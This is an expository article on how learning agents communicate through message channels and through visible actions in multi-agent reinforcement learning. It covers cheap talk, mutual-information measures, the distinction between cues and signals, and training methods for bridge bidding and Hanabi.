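# Implicit and explicit communication among learning agents

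## Learning agents, message channels and information

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each program usually perceives only part of that environment, so it can often do better with information from the others. The designer may supply a message channel, used only to send symbols that change nothing in the environment except what the receiver observes. Information sent through this channel is explicit communication. Programs can also convey information through their visible behaviour, such as where they move or which object they pick up. This is called implicit communication, though the term's exact limits are disputed.

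On either route, the programs begin without an agreed code and develop a pattern of sending and responding during training, called a learned protocol. Because nobody wrote this protocol down, researchers have to work out from the programs' behaviour whether they communicate and by which route.

### A scout and a follower

An agent is a program that receives input from an environment and chooses actions in it. For example, two agents, a scout and a follower, are in a corridor with a room at each end, and a coin toss decides which room contains a target. Only the scout can see into both rooms, but the follower has to enter the one with the target. What an agent perceives at a given step is its observation. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually with probabilities, such as turning left with probability 0.9 after symbol A. The reward is a number that the environment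 returns after each step. Here, it is 1 for both agents when the follower enters the room with the target, and 0 otherwise.

Before training, the scout sends symbols at random and the follower ignores them. Half of all episodes (runs of the task from start to finish) still end in a reward by luck. A learning rule then adjusts the policies. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes the common REINFORCE rule, which raises the weight of actions that led to a positive reward and lowers the weight of the others.

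Algebra shows how a code can develop from this. Suppose the scout sends A with probability ½ + e when the target is on the left and ½ − e when it is on the right, and otherwise sends B. Suppose also that the follower turns left with probability ½ + d after A and ½ − d after B. The follower then finds the target with probability ½ + 2ed. If e and d both start slightly above zero, the follower does better than chance, and training increases both numbers until A reliably signals left. If both start slightly below zero, B comes to signal left, which works just as well.

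*Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) uses a fuller version of this task. The speaker sees a whole maze from outside and has five symbols, one of which counts as silence. The listener walks the maze towards a target in one of four corners, and both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener arrives within 100 steps. The shortest route takes nine steps. A listener without memory needs nine messages if it sees nothing of the maze and two if it sees the three cells ahead of it. A listener with memory can manage with a single message, because it can keep acting on a message it received several steps earlier.

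### The game in symbols

Researchers usually describe such tasks as partially observable Markov games. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, build a game for N agents from these parts:

- a set of states S, where a state is a full description of the environment, together with a distribution ρ over starting states;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Oᵢ;
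- a transition function T, which gives the probability T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) that state s′ follows state s when the agents take actions a₁ to a_N;
- for each agent, a function oᵢ that fixes what it observes in each state, and a function rᵢ that fixes its reward for each state and combination of actions.

Agent i has a policy πᵢ, which is trained to maximise the agent's expected return, where the return is the sum of γᵗrᵢᵗ over all time steps t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. Kalinowska and colleagues set it to 0.99, so the reward for reaching a target is multiplied by about 0.91 after nine steps and about 0.37 after a hundred.

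The transition function is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and actions. An agent inside the game never sees the full state, so the best information it has is often its state history, the record of past positions, actions and observations that it has seen or remembers. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore defines a policy as a mapping from histories to actions, and warns that a policy based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one based on history.

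Amato studies the version in which all agents share one reward, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). This problem is very large because an agent's policy must specify an action for every history it could face. With two possible observations, two actions and five time steps, an agent can face 31 histories, so it has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion. A pair of agents has more than 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations of policies. Comparing them all is infeasible even in this small example, so learning algorithms run sample episodes and improve their current policies.

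Each agent's action set consists of environment actions, Aᵢᵉ, and messages, Aᵢᵐ. Environment actions, such as a move, a bid or a pick-up, change the world or the agent's own state. Messages do not appear in the transition function. If the scout sends B instead of A while both agents make the same moves, the probability of each possible next position stays the same, and only the follower's observation changes.

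*Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) lists two ways to combine the action sets Aᵢᵉ and Aᵢᵐ. With the product, Aᵢᵉ × Aᵢᵐ, an agent moves and speaks in the same step. With the union, Aᵢᵉ ∪ Aᵢᵐ, which Lowe and colleagues use, each action is either a move or a message. Taken literally, the union makes an agent give up a move to speak, which matters a good deal when time is short. In *A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2024) describe a third option, which keeps the action sets unchanged and adds a separate message space M to the game. They also point out that agents can communicate without messages, since one agent's actions can change what another observes.

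None of these definitions assigns meanings to messages in advance. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes agent i's message as mᵢ = fᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ), where oᵢ is its observation and hᵢ is its internal state. The receiver pools incoming messages into a summary cᵢ and draws its action from the policy πᵢ(oᵢ, cᵢ). Training adjusts the sending function and the policy to increase reward, and the two jointly determine what each symbol means.

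### Cheap talk

Most of this research lets agents send messages at no cost. The idea comes from economics, where *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defined cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. In the game above, this means setting the cost of a message to zero.

Letting agents send messages without penalty does not always help them. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which messages carry no information and no player gains by changing its policy alone. In the corridor, when e and d are both zero, the success rate ½ + 2ed stays at one half if only one agent changes. Changing e has no effect because the follower is not responding to the symbols, and changing d has no effect because the symbols are noise. Untrained agents start very close to this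 point and can fail to leave it, even when a perfect code is available and would benefit both.

Conflicting interests limit what cheap talk can convey. Wolitzky observes that babbling is the only equilibrium when one player's gain is the other's loss. When interests conflict only partly, the sender can still convey some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) model a better-informed sender that divides the range of what it might know into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. Learning agents have similar difficulty. Kalinowska and colleagues report that in many studies selfish agents do not learn to use a cheap-talk channel effectively, and that a shared reward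 is one remedy.

Some designers discourage messages instead. Kalinowska and colleagues tried a penalty of between 0.01 and 0.1 for each message other than silence. In another version, the listener had to stand still for a step to request a message. Both methods could reduce needless messages, but the pause did so more effectively and, unlike the penalty, did not hinder the agents from developing a code in the first place.

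### Measuring shared information

To go beyond the success rate, a researcher needs a number for how closely a message and a later action go together. The usual choice is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were unrelated. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. The result is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

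Suppose that a record of many episodes in the corridor gives these joint probabilities:

| | Follower turns left | Follower turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Scout sends A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Scout sends B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each symbol and each turn has an overall probability of 0.5, so if symbols and turns were unrelated, every cell would be 0.25. The two cells with 0.4 each contribute 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), about 0.271. The two cells with 0.1 each contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), about −0.132. The total is about 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1. An observer who knows the symbol can predict the turn four times in five, but being wrong one time in five still leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

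Mutual information is symmetrical, so it cannot show which variable influenced the other, or whether either did. For example, the message channel could be broken while a lamp hangs on the left or right of the corridor with equal probability. When the lamp is on the left, the scout has learned to send A and the follower has learned to turn left. Each responds to the lamp independently, with a reliability of about 0.887. The resulting table is the same as before, with the same 0.28 bits of mutual information, even though no symbol arrived. The lamp is a common cause of both agents' behaviour, so their actions correlate although neither agent influences the other.

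Conditional mutual information deals with such cases. It is the mutual information of two variables that remains once a third, Z, is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(z) Σ p(x, y | z) log [ p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) ].

In practice, one computes the mutual information separately for each value of Z and takes the weighted average. In the broken-channel case, conditioning on the lamp's position reduces the mutual information between symbol and turn from 0.28 bits to zero.

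The correction can also increase the measured information. Suppose the channel works again, A means "towards the lamp", B means "away from the lamp", and the follower always complies. Since the lamp hangs on either side equally often, A precedes left and right turns equally often, and the plain mutual information between message and turn is zero. Given the lamp's position, it is one bit. The measure therefore detects the communication only if the researcher thinks to condition on the lamp's position.

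### What success can show

How much a good score reveals about communication depends on what else the agents can do. Wagner, Reggia and colleagues sorted simulations on this basis in *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* (2003). In a nonsituated simulation (later authors often write "unsituated"), agents only send and receive signals. The typical case is a coding game, in which one agent receives an arbitrary "meaning" and encodes it as a signal, another decodes the signal, and the pair succeeds if the two meanings match. In a situated simulation, agents also act on a world, for instance by finding food or avoiding predators. An agent that can perceive objects is situated only if its outputs can also affect the environment or its own internal state.

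Kalinowska and colleagues use "situated" only for the version of their maze in which the listener must choose between moving and asking for a message. They acknowledge that this departs slightly from the older definition. Their listener is situated in every version by Wagner's criterion, because it moves through the maze.

In an unsituated game, success is good evidence that the messages work. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a standard example, a referential game in which the sender sees two photographs, say of a dog and a car, and knows which one is the target. It sends one symbol to the receiver, which sees the same photographs in random order and has to pick the target. The receiver has no other clue to the target, so a score reliably above one half means that the symbol carried information and that the receiver used it. This inference depends on the random order, because without it a receiver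 could learn that the target usually comes first and score well even with the channel switched off.

Such games leave out much of what makes communication interesting, as *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (2024) argues. In its richer environments, agents came to communicate only when it was relevant. But this realism also makes success harder to interpret, because a follower can succeed with or without communication. If the target in the corridor is on the left in eight episodes out of ten, a follower that always turns left succeeds 80 per cent of the time without any information from the scout. A follower that watches which way the scout drifts might do equally well, and so might one that responds to symbols.

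In the experiments in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017), agents learned different behaviours depending on what they could perceive. The agents moved about a plane, and some had private goals that another agent had to carry out, such as going to a particular landmark. When they could neither exchange symbols nor see each other, they learned in training to head for the centre of all the landmarks, which limits the loss when nobody knows the goal. Their average test reward was −0.920, compared with −0.392 with symbols. When symbols were disabled but agents could see each other's position and gaze, the agent that knew the goal looked at the landmark and the other went there. When gaze was also hidden, the agent that knew the goal walked to the landmark to guide the other. When the other agent could perceive neither symbols nor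 its partner, the one that knew the goal pushed it to the right place, which earned the team its reward without conveying any information.

An obvious way to check whether agents use a message channel is to compare their reward with and without it. Lowe and colleagues accept that if adding a channel raises the reward, the agents must be using it to transmit some information. But they regard reward as a loose measure in situated games, where one algorithm may outscore another only because its agents act better. Lazaridou and Baroni are more sceptical, because a channel also adds network capacity, which may have helped the agents learn even if they never used the channel to communicate. Their objection is the stronger one wherever the two versions differ in more than the messages. It leaves open how much of a team's reward in a situated game comes from messages, from agents watching each other,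 and from habit. The same agents may rely on all three within one episode.

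## What makes communication implicit

Suppose the scout in the corridor has no message channel but steps to the left whenever the target is on the left. The follower sees the step and goes left as well. Most researchers would call this implicit communication. Some would say so because the information travels through a step, an action not designed for sending messages. Others would say so because the scout did not intend to tell the follower anything. Biologists would ask why the scout steps left, and whether the follower's response is part of the reason. These criteria of channel, intention and origin often agree, but they disagree often enough that a claim about implicit communication means little until the reader knows which one it uses.

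### The channel

The channel criterion is the easiest to apply. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 29 publications, defines implicit communication by the lack of a dedicated channel: agents embed signals in their actions or in changes to the environment. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, write the difference out in terms of what an agent observes. In their game, pursuers chase an evader. Without a message channel, pursuer 1 observes at time t

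o₁,ₜ = [q₁,ₜ, q₂,ₜ, qₑ,ₜ],

which are the positions of itself, its partner and the evader. With a channel it observes

o₁,ₜ = [q₁,ₜ, q₂,ₜ, qₑ,ₜ, m₂,ₜ₋₁],

where the extra entry is the message that its partner sent one step earlier. Anyone can settle the matter by reading the environment's code, without knowing how the agents trained or what their symbols mean.

The channel criterion identifies the route that information takes, but not necessarily its source. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) simulated robots that foraged in groups of ten. Their arena held food and poison, which a robot could tell apart only at very close range. Each robot also had a ring of blue lights that the others could see. In one experiment, every robot's light switched on at random, with probability 0.5 at each time step,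 so whether a robot's light was on carried no information. But robots that had found the food stayed beside it, which made the area around it bluer. Within about ten generations of artificial selection, the robots had evolved to approach blue light. The lights' only use was to affect what other robots saw, so this is explicit communication by the channel criterion, even though all the information came from where the robots were standing.

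Gestures cause the opposite difficulty. Grupen and colleagues reserve "explicit communication" for messages sent over a dedicated channel, but they also class gestures made with ordinary actions as non-verbal explicit communication. No channel separates a gesture from any other movement. A gesture seems to differ in being meant to inform, so the distinction depends on intention after all.

### Intention

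Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, distinguished explicit from implicit communication by the sender's intention. They called communication explicit when "the sender has the goal of sharing specific information", and implicit when it conveys information that is inherent in behaviour but not deliberately communicated. A robot communicates explicitly when it nods in answer to a question or points at an object, and implicitly when its gaze shows what it is attending to.

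They tested this on Leonardo, a humanoid robot that did not speak. People taught it the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. In one version, the robot's gaze followed the person's pointing hand. In the other, it mostly looked straight ahead, and it nodded or shook its head only in answer to a direct question. Sometimes the vision system missed a pointing gesture. People working with the first version noticed at once because the robot did not look at the button. The others found out only when they later asked the robot to do something with that button. The task took 101 seconds on average with the first version and 175 with the second (nine people in each group).

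This is decent evidence that people read a robot's behaviour and benefit from it, but it is not a clean test of the distinction between implicit and explicit communication. The first version also shrugged and made a questioning face when it had not understood, and a shrug is surely as deliberate as a nod. If the intentions that count are those of the designers, then nothing the robot did was implicit, because they programmed its gaze to inform people too.

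Nobody wrote the behaviour of a trained policy, so a particular move has no designer's intention behind it. Grupen and colleagues point out that applying the definition would mean ascribing human-like mental states to the agents and enabling them to reason about each other's mental states. A policy only assigns probabilities to actions. Two scouts might both step left with probability 0.9 when the target is on the left, one because training rewarded it for bringing the follower along, the other because fruit tends to grow on that side. Their policies could be identical, so nobody could tell from the probabilities that only one scout had the goal of informing the follower. The networks that compute the policies may differ internally, but inferring an intention from a network's weights is itself a research problem.

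One solution is to loosen the notion. In *A Conceptual Framework for Self-Organising MAS* (multi-agent systems), Omicini, Ricci and colleagues say that a behaviour must have the goal or function of informing someone to count as communication. Even a simple reactive agent can meet this condition if natural selection, reinforcement learning or a designer shaped its behaviour for its communicative effect. When a function can replace a goal, whether a behaviour counts as communication depends on how the agent came to behave that way.

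### Cues and signals

Biologists face the same difficulty with fish and insects, and many define signals by their evolutionary history. In one of several definitions that Billings and Blumstein (2019) compare, John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receiver's response also evolved. Dawkins and Krebs had earlier required that the change benefit the sender. This requirement adds little when agents share one reward, since whatever benefits one agent benefits them all.

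A cue also informs, but it did not evolve for that purpose. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives the height of a predator as an example. Other animals may have evolved to respond to this height, but it did not evolve because of its effect on them. Smit also describes coercion, in which the sender's behaviour evolved because of its effect, but the receiver did not evolve to respond to it. A push is an example. The agents that Mordatch and Abbeel observed pushing a partner to its landmark were coercing it in roughly this sense.

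For learning agents, training takes the place of evolution. A signal is then behaviour, or a message, that was shaped by its effect on an observer, while a cue informs an observer without having been shaped by the observer's response. Wittner remarks that agents have to learn to tell intentional signals from the by-products of ordinary activity. A follower gains as much from a cue as from a signal if both match the target equally often, so the distinction may matter less than it seems in the short run, but it matters when circumstances change. If the scout walks left to get fruit, the follower goes wrong when the fruit moves. If the scout walks left because the follower then comes along, further training will preserve the habit wherever the fruit grows.

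Cues can turn into signals. According to Smit, dogs at first bared their teeth only because they were about to bite. An opponent that noticed could flee or threaten in time, and selection on both sides then turned bared teeth into a separate threat display. Smit thinks signals are unlikely to arise without first being cues or coercion, because sender and receiver would need matching mutations at the same time. Untrained agents meet a similar obstacle in the babbling equilibrium, and a cue removes it. In the corridor formula, ½ + 2ed, e is already above zero if the scout walks towards the target for its own reasons, so the follower gains immediately from raising d.

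### Practical behaviour as a message

People often inform each other through actions that have a practical purpose of their own. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist and one of Omicini's co-authors, developed an account of this called behavioural implicit communication. In its standard example, one agent is collecting rubbish on one side of a road, and a second agent sees this and goes to clean the other side. The first agent would have collected the rubbish anyway, and does so in the usual way. It communicates because it is aware of the observer and lets its work also serve as the message "I am cleaning here".

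For this to happen, the action must be visible, and the observer must be able to interpret it or learn a suitable reaction. The agent must also be able to perceive how others react, so that it can begin to act in the usual way partly to produce that reaction. Omicini and colleagues therefore deny that a fleeing animal communicates its movements to the predator, or that a hostile intruder communicates its position to whoever sees it. Both cases count as implicit communication under the channel criterion, because information passes through visible behaviour.

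*Evolution of implicit and explicit communication in a group of mobile robots* (De Greef and Nolfi, 2010) uses a much less demanding notion. It defines an "implicit signal" as one that an agent's physical position generates and that other agents detect. Grupen and colleagues adopt this definition because it makes no reference to deliberation. The name is a little misleading, because a position that others detect may be only a cue in the biologists' sense. Under this definition, the fleeing animal gives off implicit signals as it runs. The definition is also narrow, since an agent can inform others by picking up an object or making a bid without changing its position.

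It does fit a case that Marocco and Nolfi (2006) describe. Quinn and colleagues evolved a team of mobile robots to move about while staying close to one another. The robots had proximity sensors and no dedicated communication channel, yet they evolved a primitive form of implicit communication based on bodily movement.

### A partner that cannot see

To apply the origin criterion, a researcher needs to know what shaped a behaviour. With artificial agents, the researcher can find out, at least in principle, by running the training again under different conditions. For example, they could train the scout once beside a follower that can see it and once beside a follower that cannot, and check whether the scout's behaviour differs.

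Suppose that fruit also grows in the corridor. It is worth 0.2 to the team, and in seven episodes out of ten it lies on the same side as the target. The scout sees both but has time to visit only one side. The follower still earns 1 for the team by entering the right room. If it cannot see the scout, it can only guess, and if it can, assume that it has learned to copy the scout's direction. The team's average reward is then as follows:

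| The scout always goes to | Follower cannot see the scout | Follower copies the scout |
|---|---|---|
| the fruit | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90 |
| the target's side | 0.14 + 0.50 = 0.64 | 0.14 + 1.00 = 1.14 |

When the follower cannot see the scout, the scout does best by going for the fruit. Its direction still carries about 0.12 bits of information about the target, which any onlooker could use, so it is a cue. When the follower can see and copy the scout, the scout does best by always walking to the target's side, and its direction then carries a full bit. In the three out of ten episodes where the fruit and the target are on different sides, the scout gives up the fruit only if the follower can see the scout, which is good evidence that its direction is a signal.

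In real training, two runs under identical conditions can end in different policies, so the comparison needs many runs of each kind. The scout may also develop behaviour specific to an unseeing partner, such as the pushing that Mordatch and Abbeel observed. A seeing partner moves differently and may get in the scout's way, and the scout may adapt to that without informing the partner of anything. A researcher could control for this by training a third scout beside recordings of the seeing follower, taken from episodes with the same layout. The recorded follower moves just as a seeing one would, but the scout's steps cannot affect it. If the two agents cannot touch, any remaining difference between this scout and the one with a live, seeing partner comes from what the partner sees.

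Blindfolding the follower after training would not show whether the scout's habit began as a signal or as a cue, because a scout that cannot perceive the blindfold will behave as before in either case.

Identical behaviour by the scout in both versions does not rule out a signal either. If the fruit in the corridor always lay on the target's side, both scouts would walk there and the test would find nothing. Similarly, the rubbish collector works in the usual way whether or not it means to inform anyone. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* describes a related case in evolution, where signals evolve from existing cues of an animal's quality, such as tail length. The outcomes range from displays that burden the animal heavily to signals that burden it little and are effectively equivalent to the original cue.

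Another definition in Billings and Blumstein's collection, by Searcy and Nowicki, could solve this problem. It covers traits that selection "fashioned or maintained" because they convey information. To test whether a behavior is maintained for this reason, one would remove the fruit and continue training. A scout whose partner can see should keep walking to the target's side, while a scout whose partner cannot see no longer has a reason to.

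Mitri and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but they varied whether the sender's signalling could evolve and left the receiver's sight unchanged. In their second experiment, the robots' use of the blue light could evolve. At most eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, so attracting others there could put a robot at a disadvantage. The frequency of light near the food fell from 0.5 to about 0.13, and the robots came to emit less light there than near the poison, though they never stopped altogether. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that still emitted some lost little by doing so. The receivers' response had clearly shaped the senders' behaviour, in this case towards concealment.

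### What an action tells an observer

*Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes information that an observer gets from an action's effect on the environment from information that lies in the choice of the action. Suppose the scout can open one of the two rooms, and the follower sees which door opens and what is behind it. The view through the door is environment information, and it would be just as useful if the wind had opened the door. If the scout also tends to open the door that has the target behind it, the follower can learn where the target probably is from the choice alone. This choice information depends entirely on the scout's policy.

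The two quantities add up. Let X be the side the target is on, A the door that opens, and O what the follower sees behind it. Then

I(X; A, O) = I(X; A) + I(X; O | A),

where I(X; A) is the choice information and I(X; O | A) is the environment information. If the scout opens the target's door eight times out of ten, its choice gives 0.28 bits and a clear view supplies the remaining 0.72. In thick mist, the follower has only the 0.28 bits. If the scout tosses a coin to pick a door, the choice gives nothing and a clear view gives the whole bit.

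A follower can use the view without knowing anything about the scout, but it can use the choice only if it has learned the scout's habits. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why general learning methods mostly pick up environment information, because agents don't know each other's policies while they are still exploring. Their method gives all agents a shared code for choosing certain actions, so that an observer can decode the choice.

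Agents can also communicate implicitly through state history. Wang and colleagues' agents base their decisions on a record of past observations and joint actions, which can contain information that the current scene lacks. If the scout steps towards the target and then steps back, it ends in the same position in every episode, so a follower that sees only the current scene learns nothing about the target. A follower that remembers the step knows which side the target is on. Sometimes the follower needs to remember more than one move. Suppose the scout turns to face one of two walls, picked at random, and then turns a second time, facing the same wall again if the target is on the left and the other wall if it is on the right. The follower can't locate the target from either turn alone, but it can from both together.

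History is best thought of as a carrier of environment information and choice information, from one earlier move or from several taken together. The carrier can be a memory or a trace that an action leaves. Omicini and colleagues count stigmergy, coordination through lasting traces such as the pheromones of ants, as a form of behavioural implicit communication in which the addressee finds the trace but does not see the act. In their example, a sergeant crosses a minefield and tells the soldiers to "walk on my prints". From then on, every footprint is also a message. Before the order, the same prints were a cue that a careful soldier might have followed anyway.

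### Hard cases

For trained agents, the clearest usage is to let the channel decide between explicit and implicit, and the origin between signal and cue. All four combinations then occur. A symbol that training has made to stand for "left" is an explicit signal, and Mitri and colleagues' random blue light was an explicit cue. The scout that gives up its fruit sends an implicit signal (in a stricter sense than De Greef and Nolfi's), while the scout that merely goes for the fruit provides an implicit cue. Some familiar cases are harder to place:

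| Case | Channel | Intention | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at an object | Implicit | Explicit | Usually a signal |
| A bid in bridge | Implicit | Explicit | Signal |
| A hint in Hanabi | Implicit, with a reservation | Explicit | Signal |
| Standing still when there is nothing to fetch | Implicit | Unclear | Cue or signal |
| Keeping fixed roles without seeing each other | No message | No message | Neither |

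Pointing is an environment action because it moves the agent's own body, yet Breazeal and colleagues give it as a model example of explicit communication. Reaching for an object looks much the same and also shows what the agent is interested in, but it is useful in itself because it lets the agent grasp the object. Repeatedly stretching out an arm towards things without ever grasping them benefits the agent only if somebody responds.

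Bridge partners communicate in a rich code without a message channel. They cannot see each other's cards, and they take turns with their opponents to bid for the number of tricks they will try to win. Each bid rules out all lower ones, and the last bid becomes the contract, so bids change the game and are not cheap talk. Partners still agree in advance to give some bids meanings that have little to do with their literal sense. For example, a player may bid two clubs to ask about their partner's hand.

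In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. A player can use one of the team's tokens to give a hint, telling another player which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Wang and colleagues treat hints as implicit communication because the game has no separate channel, and giving a hint is indeed an environment action, since using a token changes the state of the game. But every hint uses one token, so the choice of hint changes only what the players observe, as a message would. The literal content of a hint, for example that two of a player's cards are red, is environment information, and the rules guarantee that it is true. Players also ask why their partner chose this hint over the others, perhaps because one of the red cards is safe to play. The reason is choice information, and inferring it depends on an understanding between the players.

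An agent might walk about when it sees fruit to fetch and stand still when it doesn't. Its partner can learn from the stillness as well as the walking, since an agent standing still has presumably seen no fruit. If walking uses energy, the agent would stand still even if no partner were watching, so the stillness is a cue. If walking uses no energy, an agent with no fruit to fetch might just as well wander. If it then wanders beside a partner that cannot see it but stands still beside one that can, the stillness is probably a signal. An observer who saw only the final learned behaviour could not tell whether the stillness was a cue or a signal.

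The last case in the table is coordination without communication. Grupen and colleagues trained pursuers that could see themselves and the evader but not each other, and each pursuer learned to approach from its own side. Similarly, drivers who all keep to the right pass each other safely because of a convention, a settled pattern of behaviour that each follows because it works when the others follow it too. Communication requires information to pass from one agent to another during an episode, but a convention about who does what can work without any such transfer. Communication can also rely on a convention, as when two agents settle on A for "left", but the symbol must still reach the other agent each time.

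Correlation does not reliably separate the two. If each pursuer always takes the same side, their choices never vary and the mutual information between them is zero. If both choose sides based on a common cause, like the lamp in the corridor, the mutual information can reach one bit. Hiding the partners from each other is not quite conclusive either. Grupen and colleagues' evader steers away from all the pursuers, so its path holds some information about where the unseen ones are, and a pursuer could in principle learn to use it. Testing whether it does would require moving one pursuer off its usual side and checking whether its partner adjusts.

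## How agents learn to inform each other through actions

To learn from an action, an observer has to know how likely the agent was to take it in each possible situation. Suppose that a bridge player bids high with probability 0.9 on a strong hand and 0.2 on a weak one, and that the player's partner starts out thinking both hands equally likely. After a high bid, the probability of a strong hand is

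(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82,

and after a low bid it is about 0.11. A partner who assumes that the player bids high equally often on both hands stays at 0.5 and learns nothing. One who has the two probabilities the wrong way round ends up at 0.18 after a high bid, which is worse than ignoring it.

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the general form of this calculation. In simplified notation, an observer that gives a hidden fact x the probability B(x) and then sees its partner take action a should update to

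P(x | a) = π(a | x) B(x) / Σ π(a | x′) B(x′),

where π(a | x) is the probability that the partner's policy takes a when x is true. The update extracts the choice information in the action, so it is only as good as the observer's idea of π. During training, π keeps changing. A reading that was right early on may be wrong later, and a player gains little from bidding informatively until its partner reads the bids correctly. Researchers have found several ways to keep a policy and its reading in step.

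### Alternating between bidding and reading

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, train the two in turn, a method they call policy-belief learning. Their main test is bridge bidding without competition: one pair bids and the opponents always pass. Each player has two neural networks. The belief network estimates the partner's cards from the bids so far, and the policy network chooses a bid from the player's own cards, this estimate and the bidding history. Training then runs as follows:

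1. Train a policy that ignores the partner.
2. Let two copies of the current policy bid together, and record their bids and hands.
3. Train the belief network on this record to predict the hands from the bids.
4. Keep the belief network fixed, and train the policy on the game's reward plus a bonus for informing the partner.
5. Return to step 2.

For a single fact, such as whether the hand is strong, the bonus is log b_new − log b_best, where b_new is the probability that the partner's belief network assigns to the truth after the bid and b_best is the highest probability it assigned at any earlier point. A bid that raises the partner's estimate from 0.5 to 0.82 receives a bonus of about 0.71 bits, and one that lowers it to 0.18 receives about −1.46 bits. Because the bonus compares against the best earlier estimate, a player that misleads its partner and then corrects the mistake does not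 recover the loss. Computing the bonus requires access to the partner's belief network, which the players have only during training.

Tian and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and measuring the results on 30,000 deals, averaged over six training runs. Players that ignored their partners improved quickly but soon stalled, and the full method overtook them after about 400 iterations. Players with a belief network but no bonus did better than those players but fell behind the full method later in training. The full method also beat a variant that trained its belief network once and never returned to step 2.

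The bonus helps, but part of the benefit comes without it. That part may not involve signals, because a belief network can also learn to interpret bids that a player would have made anyway, which are cues. The bonus rewards a player specifically for affecting the partner's estimate, so bidding shaped by the bonus is a signal by the origin criterion.

In one auction, a player's first pass made its partner lower its estimate of the high cards in every suit. Later bids of one club and one heart each raised the other player's estimate for the suit named. The order of the bids also mattered, since players that could recall only the latest bid did worse than those that could recall the whole auction.

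The same bonus worked in a task with movement. A guide could see which of three landmarks was the goal, but only the listener's distance from the goal counted towards their shared reward. Without the bonus, the listener learned to ignore the guide and head for the middle of the landmarks, much as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did when they could not communicate. With the bonus, the guide walked to the goal and the listener followed. The agents had separate belief networks trained on different data, and the guide used its own network in place of the listener's. This worked because the two networks were similar enough, but how far they can differ before it fails is an open question.

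A pair trained to bid informatively may still settle on a poor code. In the corridor, where the follower succeeds with probability ½ + 2ed, a pair that uses A for "left" always succeeds (e = d = ½). If one agent alone switches to B for "left", the pair always fails. Even if the second code sacrificed less reward or conveyed more information, neither agent could profitably switch to it first. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, address this problem by changing the policy at several decision points together, including those of different players. They prove that the total change in expected reward is a sum of terms that are zero wherever the policy is unchanged, so joint changes take much less computation to evaluate. In full competitive bidding, their agent beat WBridge5, a championship-winning program, by 0.63 International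 Matching Points (the standard unit of bridge scoring) per deal. The best earlier result was 0.41, and specialists regard even 0.1 as a real improvement.

### Decoding actions in Hanabi

A bridge bid has no preset meaning, so everything it conveys about the bidder's cards is choice information. A hint in Hanabi also has literal content. Hanabi players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card, up to 25. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. Each hint uses up a token, and the team starts with eight, so there are never enough tokens to describe every card.

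Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the acting player's policy public so that the other players interpret its actions according to the policy it is using. At each turn, all players compute the same table from information they all have, using a shared network and random seed. The table lists an action for every set of cards the acting player might see. The acting player looks up the cards it sees and takes the listed action, and the others rule out every set of cards for which the table lists a different action. If the table lists "hint red" exactly when the partner's newest card is playable, a partner who receives that hint knows it can play that card, whatever its colour.

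The method also removes a conflict between exploring and communicating during training. Learning agents have to try random actions to discover better ones, but a random action reveals nothing about what the agent sees. When the agents randomise over whole tables, they still explore, and each action keeps a definite meaning because everyone knows the table.

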